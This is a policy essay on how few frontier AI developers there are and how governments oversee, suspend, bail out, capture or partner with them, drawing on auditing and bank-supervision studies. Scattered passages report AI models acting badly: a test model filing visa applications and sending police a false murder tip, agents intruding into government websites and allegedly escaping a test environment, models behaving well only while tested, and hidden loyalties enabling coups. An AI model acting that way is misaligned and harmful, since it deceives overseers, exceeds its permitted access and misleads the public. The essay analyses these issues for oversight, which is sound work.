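This is encouraging for anyone worried that leading developers are already too necessary to punish. A government cut off every customer's access to one of the world's strongest models, and the company changed its product to restore it. But the order named only foreign nationals, so officials may not have expected Americans to lose access too. Customers also kept Anthropic's previous models, so the order was much milder than suspending the company. Even so, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check how far they had built such models into their own tools and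 how they would operate without them. If businesses follow this advice, the next suspension will disrupt them less, which will make it easier for a regulator to order.

Anthropic's account of the order raises a different concern, that the government may have used a severe measure on thin evidence. Anthropic, which is not a neutral source, said that the letter gave no details of the danger. Officials seemed to be worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, but the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found only a few minor software flaws that were already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. If this account is right, the government could act on such evidence partly because the measure did little harm to the public. When suspensions do the public little harm, an overseer needs some other reason to be careful with them, such as a duty to explain the order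 or a court that can review it quickly.

### How long models will stay interchangeable

Both episodes depended on other models being nearly as good. A week before the Fable 5 order, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that ChatGPT and Claude were fairly interchangeable, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of each other for about two years. This is the best reason to doubt that any frontier developer is indispensable today. It applies to customers who can switch, and the Pentagon at first couldn't.

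Cotra doesn't expect rivals' models to remain close substitutes if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its nearest rival. At the usual pace of progress, most customers would hardly notice the difference between their models. If AI makes research ten times as fast for everyone, the same three-month lead equals two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and the rival's model becomes a poor substitute. METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. At that rate, a three-month lead would equal about six months of progress at the old pace, which is a wider gap but probably not yet wide enough to stop a regulator from acting.

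The suspension table leaves this out because it treats all models as equally good. Suppose there are six developers with ample capacity, and a suspended company's customers all move to one rival. If the rival's model can do 95 per cent of the useful work the suspended model did, the customers lose 5 per cent of that work. If it can do only 40 per cent, they lose 60 per cent, and only a second developer near the frontier would reduce that loss, not more developers with similarly weak models.

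In Cotra's worst case, the leading company's AI would be so capable that only the same AI could defend against it. Police and the military would then rely on the company they might need to restrain. The company might also keep its best models for its own use, in which case suspending its sales would achieve nothing.

Governments could try to keep several developers roughly equal, but Cotra thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave each developer less time for safety. She prefers two other measures. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally, which would stop a leader from building up a private advantage. The second would require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly changing that.

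Neither measure would make the leading developer easier to suspend. The first might make it harder, since more customers would come to depend on the strongest model. But selling the model would let outsiders examine it, and rivals could use it to speed up their own research. The second would limit what an indispensable company could do with its position. Cotra notes that both measures need a third party to verify them. If the verifier caught the leader cheating, someone would still have to impose a penalty that the public could bear.

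### When the economy depends on the developers

A company can also become indispensable through its debts and its share price. If a developer went bankrupt, its customers might easily move to a rival, but its lenders, suppliers and shareholders might still take heavy losses. A government that feared those losses might rescue the company, or avoid any penalty that could bankrupt it.

The public argument over AI began in November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure. She withdrew the remark after an outcry, and the government rejected the idea, as Freezenet's *US Government Rejects AI Industry Bailout Request, Bubble Continues to Raise Concerns* recounts. David Sacks, the White House adviser, reasoned that America had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place.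 Weeks later he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of America's economic growth and that a reversal "would risk recession".

The two statements are compatible. Having five companies protects the public if one of them fails for reasons specific to it, but much less if all five have borrowed money based on the same forecast of demand and the forecast is wrong.

#### The case against bailouts

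*No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report Matthew Scherer wrote for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute in May 2026, makes the most detailed argument against a rescue. Governments usually defend a bailout by saying that the company is too large or strategic to lose, or that its collapse might spread to others. They also say that it deserves help because it is basically sound or was hit by an outside shock. Scherer rejects these arguments for AI because he thinks the industry is not vital to the economy, its companies are not like banks, and governments could deal with the effects of a crash in better ways.

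His comparison with banks is the strongest part. A bank's depositors can all demand their money on the same day, and one bank's failure can start a run on the next, whereas a chatbot's customers have no deposits to withdraw. But AI companies have borrowed heavily, partly from lenders outside the regular banking system, and Scherer says that poor disclosure makes the total risk hard to judge. He also reports that eight large American technology companies made up 36 per cent of the value of the S&P 500 share index in March 2026, and that about 60 per cent of Americans own shares. A fall in those shares would put great pressure on politicians, whether or not it spread through the banks.

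His claim that AI isn't strategically important is weaker. By the time the report came out, the Pentagon was working hard to get several frontier models into its classified systems, and it has since treated access to them as a military need. That makes the technology strategically important, but not necessarily any one company, because a government could let a developer's shareholders lose everything and still keep the developer's models running.

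Scherer borrows the legal scholar Cheryl Block's distinction between overt and covert bailouts. In an overt bailout, the government guarantees a company's loans or buys its shares, which everyone can see, while a covert bailout relieves the company of taxes or other legal duties. A regulator would be giving a developer a covert bailout if it postponed safety tests because the delay they caused might bankrupt the company, and the public might never hear of it.

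A developer that expects a rescue may also take risks it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a planned data centre has an even chance of gaining its developer $10 billion or losing it $15 billion. The average result is a loss of $2.5 billion, so a sensible developer would refuse. If the developer expects the government to cover any loss above $5 billion, its average result becomes a gain of $2.5 billion and it goes ahead, while the public takes on an average loss of $5 billion. Having fewer and larger developers makes this worse, because each can be more confident that the government won't let it fail.

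The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that an American bailout has already begun, citing tax credits for data centres, help with exports, faster government adoption of AI and direct investment in AI companies. The institute defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, but most of these measures promote growth in an industry that isn't collapsing. They could still make a later rescue more likely, since officials who have promoted an industry will find it embarrassing to let it fail.

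#### What a crash would leave behind

If the government refused to help AI companies in a crash, the survivors might be harder to punish than the companies are now. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that, unless regulators act first, dominant companies could absorb their weaker rivals, much as large railroads did in the nineteenth century. Google and Meta could probably outlast a long slump in AI because they earn most of their money from advertising, but companies that sell little except AI might not.

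In the suspension model, if a crash cut the number of developers from six to three, suspending one would remove 20 per cent of the service instead of none. As with Andersen, the number could fall without the kind of merger that antitrust officials normally block. They could review the sale of a bankrupt developer, but they would be under pressure to approve it if the alternative was closure.

Open-weight models might soften the effect. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that they could remain useful after a crash, somewhat as railway track outlived the companies that laid it. They would be adequate substitutes for many customers, but not for those who need frontier models.

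An article from Vanderbilt Law School proposes that Congress separate ownership of AI models from ownership of data centres and hardware, because companies with a stake in both tend to overbuild. The separation would also make a developer's suspension or bankruptcy less disruptive. If a developer rents its chips from an independent company, a rival can rent them as soon as the developer stops using them.

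Refusing bailouts can therefore conflict with preserving competition. A rescue might keep a fourth or fifth developer in business, but it would lead all of them to expect another. Bankruptcy offers a compromise similar to what the CorpWatch column wanted for Andersen: the owners lose their money, prosecutors pursue anyone who broke the law, and the business continues under new management. This would work best if the courts and the company had planned for it in advance, because a developer's researchers could leave for a rival within days. A rescue in exchange for shares would avoid this risk, but it would make the government part-owner of a company it might later need to punish.

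## When government and developers become partners

A government that owns part of a developer may also buy its models, protect it from foreign spies and regulate it. Each role can be useful, but a government that fills all of them has reasons unrelated to safety to be lenient with the company. The company also has reasons to please officials beyond complying with the law.

In the suspension model with four developers, a regulator gives up $400 million of service to prevent $500 million of harm, so it suspends the developer. Suppose the government also owns 5 per cent of that developer and needs it for a military project. If a suspension would cut the developer's value by $1.5 billion and delay the project at a cost of $50 million, the government would lose another $125 million, bringing the total to $525 million. A government that counted these losses would not suspend the developer, even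 though the danger is the same.

The government's extra roles can also improve oversight. An army that uses a model every day may notice faults that a yearly inspection would miss, and an agency that protects a developer's computers learns how secure they are. But this helps only if the knowledge reaches someone who is free to act on it.

### Why fewer projects bring closer ties

In their Forethought analysis of a single Western AGI project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect advanced AI projects to work closely with the US government however many there are. They argue that the government would become more closely integrated with each project if there were fewer of them, because there is only one president and senior officials have limited attention.

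Suppose a president and his senior advisers can spend 60 hours a month on frontier developers. Six developers would get 10 hours each, while a single developer would get all 60. Inspectors' hours are divided the same way, so a merger that lets inspectors look more closely at a company also gives its executives more time with the president. The company then gains access to more of the government's other resources, and the two become less independent of each other. If the president deals with the company every week, a scandal there also reflects partly on him.

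Hadshar and Davidson don't measure any of this. Officials can also delegate, and they will probably give AI more of their time as it becomes more important. Still, the idea is plausible, and six company leaders are already few enough to sign the White House Accord in person.

#### Charters and rivals

A government could write limits into a single project's charter. Hadshar and Davidson suggest letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, opening its risk analyses to wide scrutiny, and barring it from lobbying, buying advertisements or investing in media companies.

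But these limits would depend on policy instead of competition, and the people running the project might be the ones best placed to repeal them. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring its charter once it became very powerful, and they have seen no plan that comes close to answering this.

Competition between developers also depends on government policy. Officials can approve a merger or turn against one competitor, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. But removing a competitor takes longer than amending a charter, and the competitor can go to court.

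Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising Western development would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power, but they call the overall question very unclear. They might change their minds if several projects couldn't protect their models from theft, if governments couldn't restrain racing between companies, or if a single project gave the United States a large enough lead over China to slow down. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone with a higher estimate might accept more concentrated power in return for less racing.

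They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. Their analysis compares one project with several, so most of it doesn't apply to a fall from six developers to three, except the argument about officials' attention, which holds for every merger.

### Hidden loyalties

In the worst case, a few people could use a close partnership to seize power. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how this could happen. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that did the same work and obeyed one person would remove this obstacle.

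The systems' obedience could be a secret loyalty, and fewer projects would mean fewer outsiders able to expose it. Suppose each rival has an independent 20 per cent chance of discovering a hidden loyalty in another developer's model. With six developers, the chance that at least one of the five rivals discovers it is 67 per cent. With three developers the chance is 36 per cent, with two it is 20 per cent, and with one there are no rivals to discover it. A single project could also keep its best systems to itself more easily, because no competitor would be selling anything similar.

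This calculation has two problems. Rivals can usually test only the models that a developer sells, so they might never see one built for the military or for internal use. Having more developers also means more places where someone could plant a loyalty in a model. If each of six developers has a 2 per cent chance of having a compromised model, the chance that at least one does is 11 per cent. However, a compromised model at one of the six would face models of similar strength at the other five, while one at a single national project would face none.

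### How politicians capture companies

Politicians can capture companies without planning a coup. In a preliminary draft of *Competition and Political Power*, Ducci and Miller (2024) imagine a city with 3,000 taxis, owned either by three companies with 1,000 each or by 3,000 drivers with one each. The city's politicians want taxis to carry their campaign signs and play friendly news, and they can have the police harass owners who refuse.

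Politicians can easily frighten one driver, since the police only need to impound one car. But they would have to frighten 3,000 drivers, whereas with large companies they need to frighten only three chief executives. Each chief executive has better lawyers than a driver, but not by enough to make up for the difference in numbers.

Let *c*(*x*) be the cost of controlling a company of size *x*. Ducci and Miller assume that this cost rises more slowly than size, so that

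3 × *c*(1000*x*) < 3000 × *c*(*x*)

For example, if the cost of control rises with the square root of a company's size and one driver costs 1 unit to control, a company with 1,000 taxis costs about 32. Controlling an industry of 3,000 taxis then costs about 95 units if three such companies run it and 3,000 if every driver is independent.

Economies of scale can make a concentrated industry cheaper for a dishonest politician to control, by the same mathematics that made large banks cheaper to supervise. For an industry of fixed size, the total cost of control varies as *N*^(1−*b*), where *b* is now the power at which the cost of controlling a developer grows with its size. If that cost grows with the square root of size, *b* is 0.5. Going from six developers to three then cuts the total cost by 29 per cent, and going from three to one cuts the remainder by 42 per cent.

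Ducci and Miller also assume that a few large companies are better at lobbying than many small ones of the same total size. But small companies can make up for this by forming a trade association, while politicians can't use the association to threaten its members one by one. So they conclude that concentration may add little to an industry's influence over politicians but a lot to politicians' control over the industry. This understates how much concentration adds to the industry's influence, because free riding can keep a trade association weak. Ducci and Miller also made their two assumptions for the sake of argument and didn't test them.

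A politician who controlled several large companies could make them act together, which would amount to a merger that antitrust officials would never allow. Ducci and Miller warn that giving those officials more power could make matters worse, since a politician could threaten a company with an antitrust case to get its cooperation. As an example of political pressure, they mention allegations that President Trump steered a large Pentagon contract away from Amazon during his first term. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owned The Washington Post, which had criticised Trump.

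They also give a reason to want powerful companies to have equals. Suppose 100 people vote by majority, and one is rich enough to have 80 votes while the others have one each. If they add their votes in a random order, the rich person tips the total past half 80 per cent of the time, and each of the others does so 0.2 per cent of the time. If a second person also has 80 votes, each rich person is decisive about 25 per cent of the time, and each of the others 0.5 per cent. Wealth is now more unequal, but ordinary people have more power because the two rich people can oppose each other. This benefit would disappear if the two acted together.

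#### Licences in return for loyalty

*All The President's Money* (Kondor and Ujhelyi, 2023) studies hybrid regimes, countries that are neither full democracies nor full dictatorships. In its model, the ruler decides who may run a company and takes part of the profits in return. One of its examples is Russia. According to an account quoted in the paper, oligarchs there could profit from their companies only as a reward for loyal service to the state.

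In a simplified version, an industry earns $100 million a year, and nobody will run a company for less than $10 million. With ten companies, each owner earns $10 million and the ruler can take nothing. If he licenses only five, each earns $20 million and he can take $50 million in total, so he wants fewer companies.

The ruler's power is limited because owners can hide money or move it abroad. If he licenses only two companies, each earns $50 million. An owner who could escape with 30 per cent of that would have to receive at least $15 million to stay loyal, $5 million more than he needs to run the company. In the model, the oligarchs are the owners who get this extra payment. Kondor and Ujhelyi see them as a symptom of the ruler's greed, and even a restraint on it, because he takes less when he has to share.

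Capture can be a cause of concentration as well as a result. A ruler who controls an industry may reduce the number of companies to raise the industry's profits, so a merger that a president pushes for deserves more suspicion than one he merely allows.

An American president can't license AI developers in this way, and courts can overrule him. But Kondor and Ujhelyi expect rulers to have more power over a property developer, who depends on government permits, than over a technology company that sells to the world. Frontier AI developers have been more like the technology company, but each new government permission they need makes them more like the property developer.

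#### Telling the kinds of capture apart

| Kind of capture | Who has the upper hand | What the company gives | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capture | The company | Campaign money, information, future jobs | Favourable rules |
| Capture by threat (Ducci and Miller) | The politician | Campaign help, friendly news coverage | Freedom from harassment |
| Capture by licence (Kondor and Ujhelyi) | The ruler | A share of profits, loyalty | Permission to operate, fewer competitors |

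From outside, all three can look like a few successful companies on good terms with the government, but the difference appears when someone refuses to go along. An official may lose his budget or job for resisting a company that has captured his agency, and a company may lose its contracts or licence for resisting a politician who has captured it.

A similar test applies to the government's dealings with AI developers in 2026. A demand looks like oversight if it follows a public rule that applies to every company and that a court can review. A deal looks like partnership if both sides gain and the company could decline without losing anything but the deal. It looks like control if officials respond to a refusal by punishing the company in an unrelated matter.

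### A government stake in OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested giving the US government 5 per cent of the company through a sovereign wealth fund, which is a government-owned investment fund. VandeHei and Allen report that he has in mind something like Alaska's fund, which pays residents a share of the returns on the state's oil wealth. The plan is preliminary and would probably need approval from Congress. OpenAI was worth close to $1 trillion in September, so the stake would be worth about $50 billion, or roughly $150 for each American.

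The money alone might not change the government's behaviour much. Federal tax takes 21 per cent of corporate profits, so the government already gains when AI companies do well. If a suspension cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the fund would lose $5 billion, or about $15 per American, and few voters would campaign against a suspension over that amount.

But a tax applies to every company, while a stake in OpenAI would give the government a reason to favour OpenAI over its rivals. If OpenAI's customers moved to Anthropic during a suspension, the fund would lose money and Anthropic's shareholders would gain. A fund that owned 5 per cent of every developer would lose much less, because some of its shares would rise as others fell. Each merger would weaken that protection, and it would disappear if only one developer remained.

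So far this looks like a proposed partnership, since Altman raised the idea himself. But if the shares came with voting rights, or officials could help choose OpenAI's managers, the government would have some control over the company. If OpenAI received a contract or lighter regulation at about the same time, the shares would look more like a payment for protection.

### The Super Intelligence Force

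President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, the week after he met the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and the other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. A developer that discusses safety with them is therefore talking to people who can also bring an antitrust case or influence military contracts.

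The Force's first action followed a disclosure by Anthropic. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that one of the company's test models submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them, and one of its officials said the model hadn't hacked any department systems. An Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

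On 9 October the Force's leaders responded that AI companies must report such incidents immediately and repair any harm, and called this process "not optional." They didn't say how they would enforce it or what the penalties would be. Six days later the Force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael will build a system for companies to report incidents, and the President's science advisers will write a report on AI risk. The meeting didn't cover any new laws or rules.

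The demand's purpose looks like oversight. The government found out about the visa applications only because Anthropic told it, and a duty to report would make such disclosures depend less on goodwill. The demand also covers every AI company.

The lack of a written rule is more worrying. A company can't know whether a report after three days is late, and the Force's leaders can decide differently each time. An administration could quietly phone a company it liked and publicly condemn one it disliked. Anthropic got a public warning while it was fighting the Pentagon in court, but that isn't evidence of unequal treatment, because OpenAI confirmed its own agents' intrusions into government websites in September, before the Force existed.

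Better evidence would be a record of which companies reported incidents, how quickly they reported them, and how the Force responded. Similar responses to similar incidents would suggest oversight. A published rule with fixed deadlines and penalties would also help, especially if Congress had passed it. The 120 days end in mid-February 2027.

### Secret tests of unreleased models

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes for the US government, has been examining unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew. He says the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and says it isn't clear why officials keep it hidden.

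In some ways this is the strong overseer the United States seemed to lack. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models thoroughly. It doesn't have to rely on developers' own experts, and the government has apparently been willing to stop a release. All three chances in the three-stage formula could be high. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test of whether a model can shut down a power station might teach people how to do it.

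But secrecy makes it impossible for outsiders to tell oversight from control. Officials might have stopped a model because it was dangerous or because its developer had offended them, and the public would see nothing in either case. A developer that thought the decision was unfair might not be able to explain why in public. Other evaluators can't check the results or learn from them. And if the NSA made a mistake, such as approving a model that behaved well only during tests, nobody outside would be able to notice.

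The NSA could answer much of this without publishing its tests. If it disclosed how many models it examined and how many it stopped, with a general reason for each decision, outsiders could see whether it treated companies alike. It could also say whether a court or a committee of Congress had reviewed any of the rejections.

### The pause in cryptography research

Encryption protects bank payments and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that take too long to solve. In 2026, AI began to make some of these problems look easier. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making faster progress than expected. They believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, though they hadn't done so. These conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

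The administration asked the companies to pause this work, but VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them did. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, carried by Geo News, 2026). The NSA is also considering rules that would require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and let the agency see any significant finding first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

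Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and had promptly reported them. According to the statement, the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were consulting the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They didn't mention a pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests they weren't enthusiastic about pausing.

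The White House promoted the statement alongside one from Clayton, who called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security". In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe the joint effort as an attempt to calm people after a week of confusing warnings in which the price of Bitcoin plunged. Calming people is a good reason to coordinate, but Clayton also presented the companies' commercial success and the nation's security as one goal, which is what critics of close partnership worry about.

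#### What the small number of companies made possible

The government could reach most of the leading American researchers by asking three companies. If each company independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing a request or leaking it to the press, the chance that all of them agree and keep quiet is 73 per cent with three companies, 53 with six and 28 with twelve.

That made a quick and quiet response possible. The public may have benefited, because a leak in the summer might have alerted attackers before anyone had started moving to the newer encryption. On 2 December, the NSA called on organisations to move immediately, sooner than the companies had expected. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027.

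Because of the same secrecy, the public could not debate the pause until it was months old. Researchers outside the United States could carry on, and the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those figures are right, the pause could have used up most of the American lead in this field.

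The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American communications and breaks into other countries'. An agency that sees every new weakness first could warn the public or keep the weakness secret for its own spies to use. Secrecy is less tempting when there are several developers. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses independently, so officials had to assume that others would find them too. If a single national project had found them, the government would have had more reason to hope that nobody else knew.

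Security clearances would add another form of dependence. Companies would have to seek exemptions for their foreign researchers or keep them away from the work, and some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own results. Researchers with clearances would also have a reason not to criticise the agency, since losing a clearance could end their careers in the field.

#### Partnership or control

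The NSA made a request and the companies reported their findings voluntarily, so this looked like a partnership. Altman told a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that such choices were its own to make. But the NSA also examines these companies' unreleased models, so a company that refused would have to wonder whether its next release would take longer to approve.

The clearest evidence of whether companies were free to refuse the request would come from one that did. If it kept working on cryptography and its next model passed review as quickly as its rivals' did, the request was voluntary. A pause would look like oversight if it had a public legal basis and an end date, such as when banks and internet companies had upgraded their encryption, but like control if it continued indefinitely while the NSA did the same research itself.

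### The case for public control

Supporters of closer government involvement first appeal to democratic authority, since voters can't replace Sam Altman the way they can replace a president. Companies that decide which discoveries are too dangerous to publish are making choices that most countries leave to public officials.

Anthropic and Elon Musk also chose who would benefit from the gifts they promised. Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund, a stake that would be worth $100 billion if the company reached a value of $2 trillion. Musk promised every American child a share of SpaceX, at a total cost of about $10.5 billion. Under Altman's plan, Congress could choose who benefits, and Americans would receive their share as owners.

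Security is the other main argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that private companies couldn't protect superintelligence from foreign spies and that a government project would have to take over. Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But they note that it would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. They think the government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies.

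Kondor and Ujhelyi's model also offers some support for public control. If the ruler cares only about public welfare, he licenses as many companies as a free market would have and takes no money from them. The damage comes from rulers who want the money and institutions too weak to stop them. A country with honest leaders and strong courts might therefore gain more than it loses from a close partnership.

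The argument from democratic authority is much stronger when a legislature decides in public than when a few officials decide in private. A fund that Congress created with published terms would have a good claim to act for voters. The NSA's request to three companies had a much weaker claim, even if it was wise, because voters didn't know about it. Any powers one administration acquires over AI developers will also pass to the next, which may use them very differently.

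## Institutions that could keep oversight close without capture

Governments have limited control over how many companies reach the frontier, but they can decide who checks those companies, who pays the checkers and who may act on the findings. Reformers have proposed taking the choice of auditor away from the company, dividing power among several overseers, giving outside groups a formal role, and licensing competing private regulators.

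### Taking the choice of auditor away from the company

The White House Accord lets each developer choose its own outside auditor. Many factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have worked under a similar arrangement since 1996, when the state's High Court required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measures pollution on three visits and reports to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for cheating, and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

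These safeguards didn't work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors' readings with independent measurements at the same plants. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well under the cost of doing one properly, so many auditors probably made up some of their figures.

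The comparison was part of a two-year experiment that the researchers and the regulator ran with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. These dust readings came from plants that kept the old system. About half of the 473, chosen at random, moved to a new one:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
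- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limits. The new system cut false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors signing up.

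Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but almost entirely at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports changed what plants did mainly where a severe penalty was likely. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 per cent of cases where a plant was less than 50 per cent over.

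The plants got all the changes together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effects might fade over a longer period, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

#### What would work for six AI developers

A public body could charge every frontier developer a levy and use the money to hire evaluators. Developers could then no longer reward an evaluator for a favorable report with more work, or shop around for a more lenient one.

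Having few developers would make rechecking easier. If inspectors rechecked a fifth of all reports at random, an auditor in Gujarat who falsified ten reports would have an 89 per cent chance of at least one recheck. At the same rate, an auditor who wrote one important report a year on an AI developer would have only a 20 per cent chance of a recheck that year. But with six developers, a second team could recheck every report.

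Random assignment would be harder to copy because few organisations can examine a frontier model, whereas the Gujarat experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. If only three evaluators were available, a developer would have a one in three chance of getting its favourite. New evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work.

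A dust reading also has a right answer, whereas two teams that run the same test on an AI model and compare results may still honestly disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. A bonus for matching the second team's opinion would reward evaluators for guessing what their colleagues will say. Gujarat's auditors booked their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters just for the visit. Similarly, an AI model that recognises a test could behave well only while it is being evaluated, however honest the evaluators are.

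The regulator in Gujarat had also cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. No American agency routinely uses such a power against AI developers, so more honest audits might better inform the public without changing developers' behavior.

### Dividing power among several overseers

An honest auditor's report can still go to a captured regulator. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show how splitting a regulator's tasks among several agencies can make capture harder, even if none of the agencies is especially public-spirited.

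Suppose an inspector finds a security fault at an AI developer and offers to hide it for money. If the developer's models have passed their tests, hiding the fault is worth $10 million to the developer, because the fault is the only thing delaying a release. If the tests have also found problems, the release will be late either way, and hiding the fault is worth only $4 million. An inspector who covers both security and testing knows which case applies and can demand up to $10 million when the tests are clean. An inspector who covers only security doesn't know, so he can ask for no more than $4 million if he wants to be sure the developer accepts. Separating the two jobs therefore makes it much cheaper for a government to outbid the developer by paying inspectors for honest reports.

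The same reasoning applies to favours, such as future jobs. But it depends on the inspector making only safe offers, and one willing to gamble might demand $10 million anyway. It also depends on the inspectors not knowing what their colleagues have found, but overseers often need to share information to understand a developer.

A second overseer also has to learn how each developer works. In the hours model, one overseer with 60,000 staff-hours has a 39 per cent chance of detecting a given problem at one of six developers. If two overseers split those hours and each studies every developer, learning takes up all their time and they detect nothing. With three developers, each overseer has a 39 per cent chance of detecting the problem, and the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. A single overseer with all the hours would have a 78 per cent chance. A second overseer is therefore more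 practical when there are few developers, but it still needs its own staff or a separate subject to cover.

Whether overseers can act separately also matters a great deal. Suppose two overseers have both seen a problem, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of deciding to act. The chance of action is 84 per cent if either can act alone, but 36 per cent if both must agree. The unfinished enforcement agreement at Silicon Valley Bank was closer to the second case, because several offices had to approve it.

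#### Federal and state bank supervisors

American banking allows a direct comparison of two overseers that apply the same rules. Since the 1990s, federal and state examiners have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a fixed schedule of 12 or 18 months. The schedule doesn't depend on a bank's condition, so neither group should systematically examine banks when they are in worse health.

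*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) found that when federal and state examiners rated the same banks, federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest in the rating for a bank's management, which probably leaves the most room for judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital when federal examiners were in charge.

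State supervisors objected to the study, and their association, CSBS (2012), sent the researchers formal comments on an early version. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that the supervisors disputed some of the data and complained that two of the four economists worked in the Federal Reserve system, whose examiners appeared tougher in the study.

The conflict of interest is real, but later events give some support to the tougher ratings. Banks whose state examiners had been more lenient than the federal ones were more likely to get into severe trouble, and states with relatively lenient examiners had more bank failures. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), by other researchers, builds on this difference between examiners, using the examination schedule to study the effects of strict supervision during the 2008 financial crisis.

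Local unemployment explained more of the states' leniency than any other factor the researchers examined. State examiners also had less money and fewer skilled staff. The study found no evidence that corruption, including the hope of a job at a bank, was a cause. So the lenient examiners seem to have worried about local jobs, which is closer to indispensability than to capture. A state that relied on AI companies for jobs and taxes might be lenient for the same reason.

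The study supports having a second overseer whose concerns differ from the first's, but it gives less support to having the two take turns. Before the rotation began, both overseers examined each bank in every period, and supervision was tougher. Taking turns reduced paperwork but let the lenient examiner undo some of the strict one's work. If an AI regulator shared its duties with a state, it would be better for each to keep its own findings and powers.

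#### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The federal government had demanded reports of such incidents but hadn't announced any penalties. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that harms a whole community, neither of which was written for AI.

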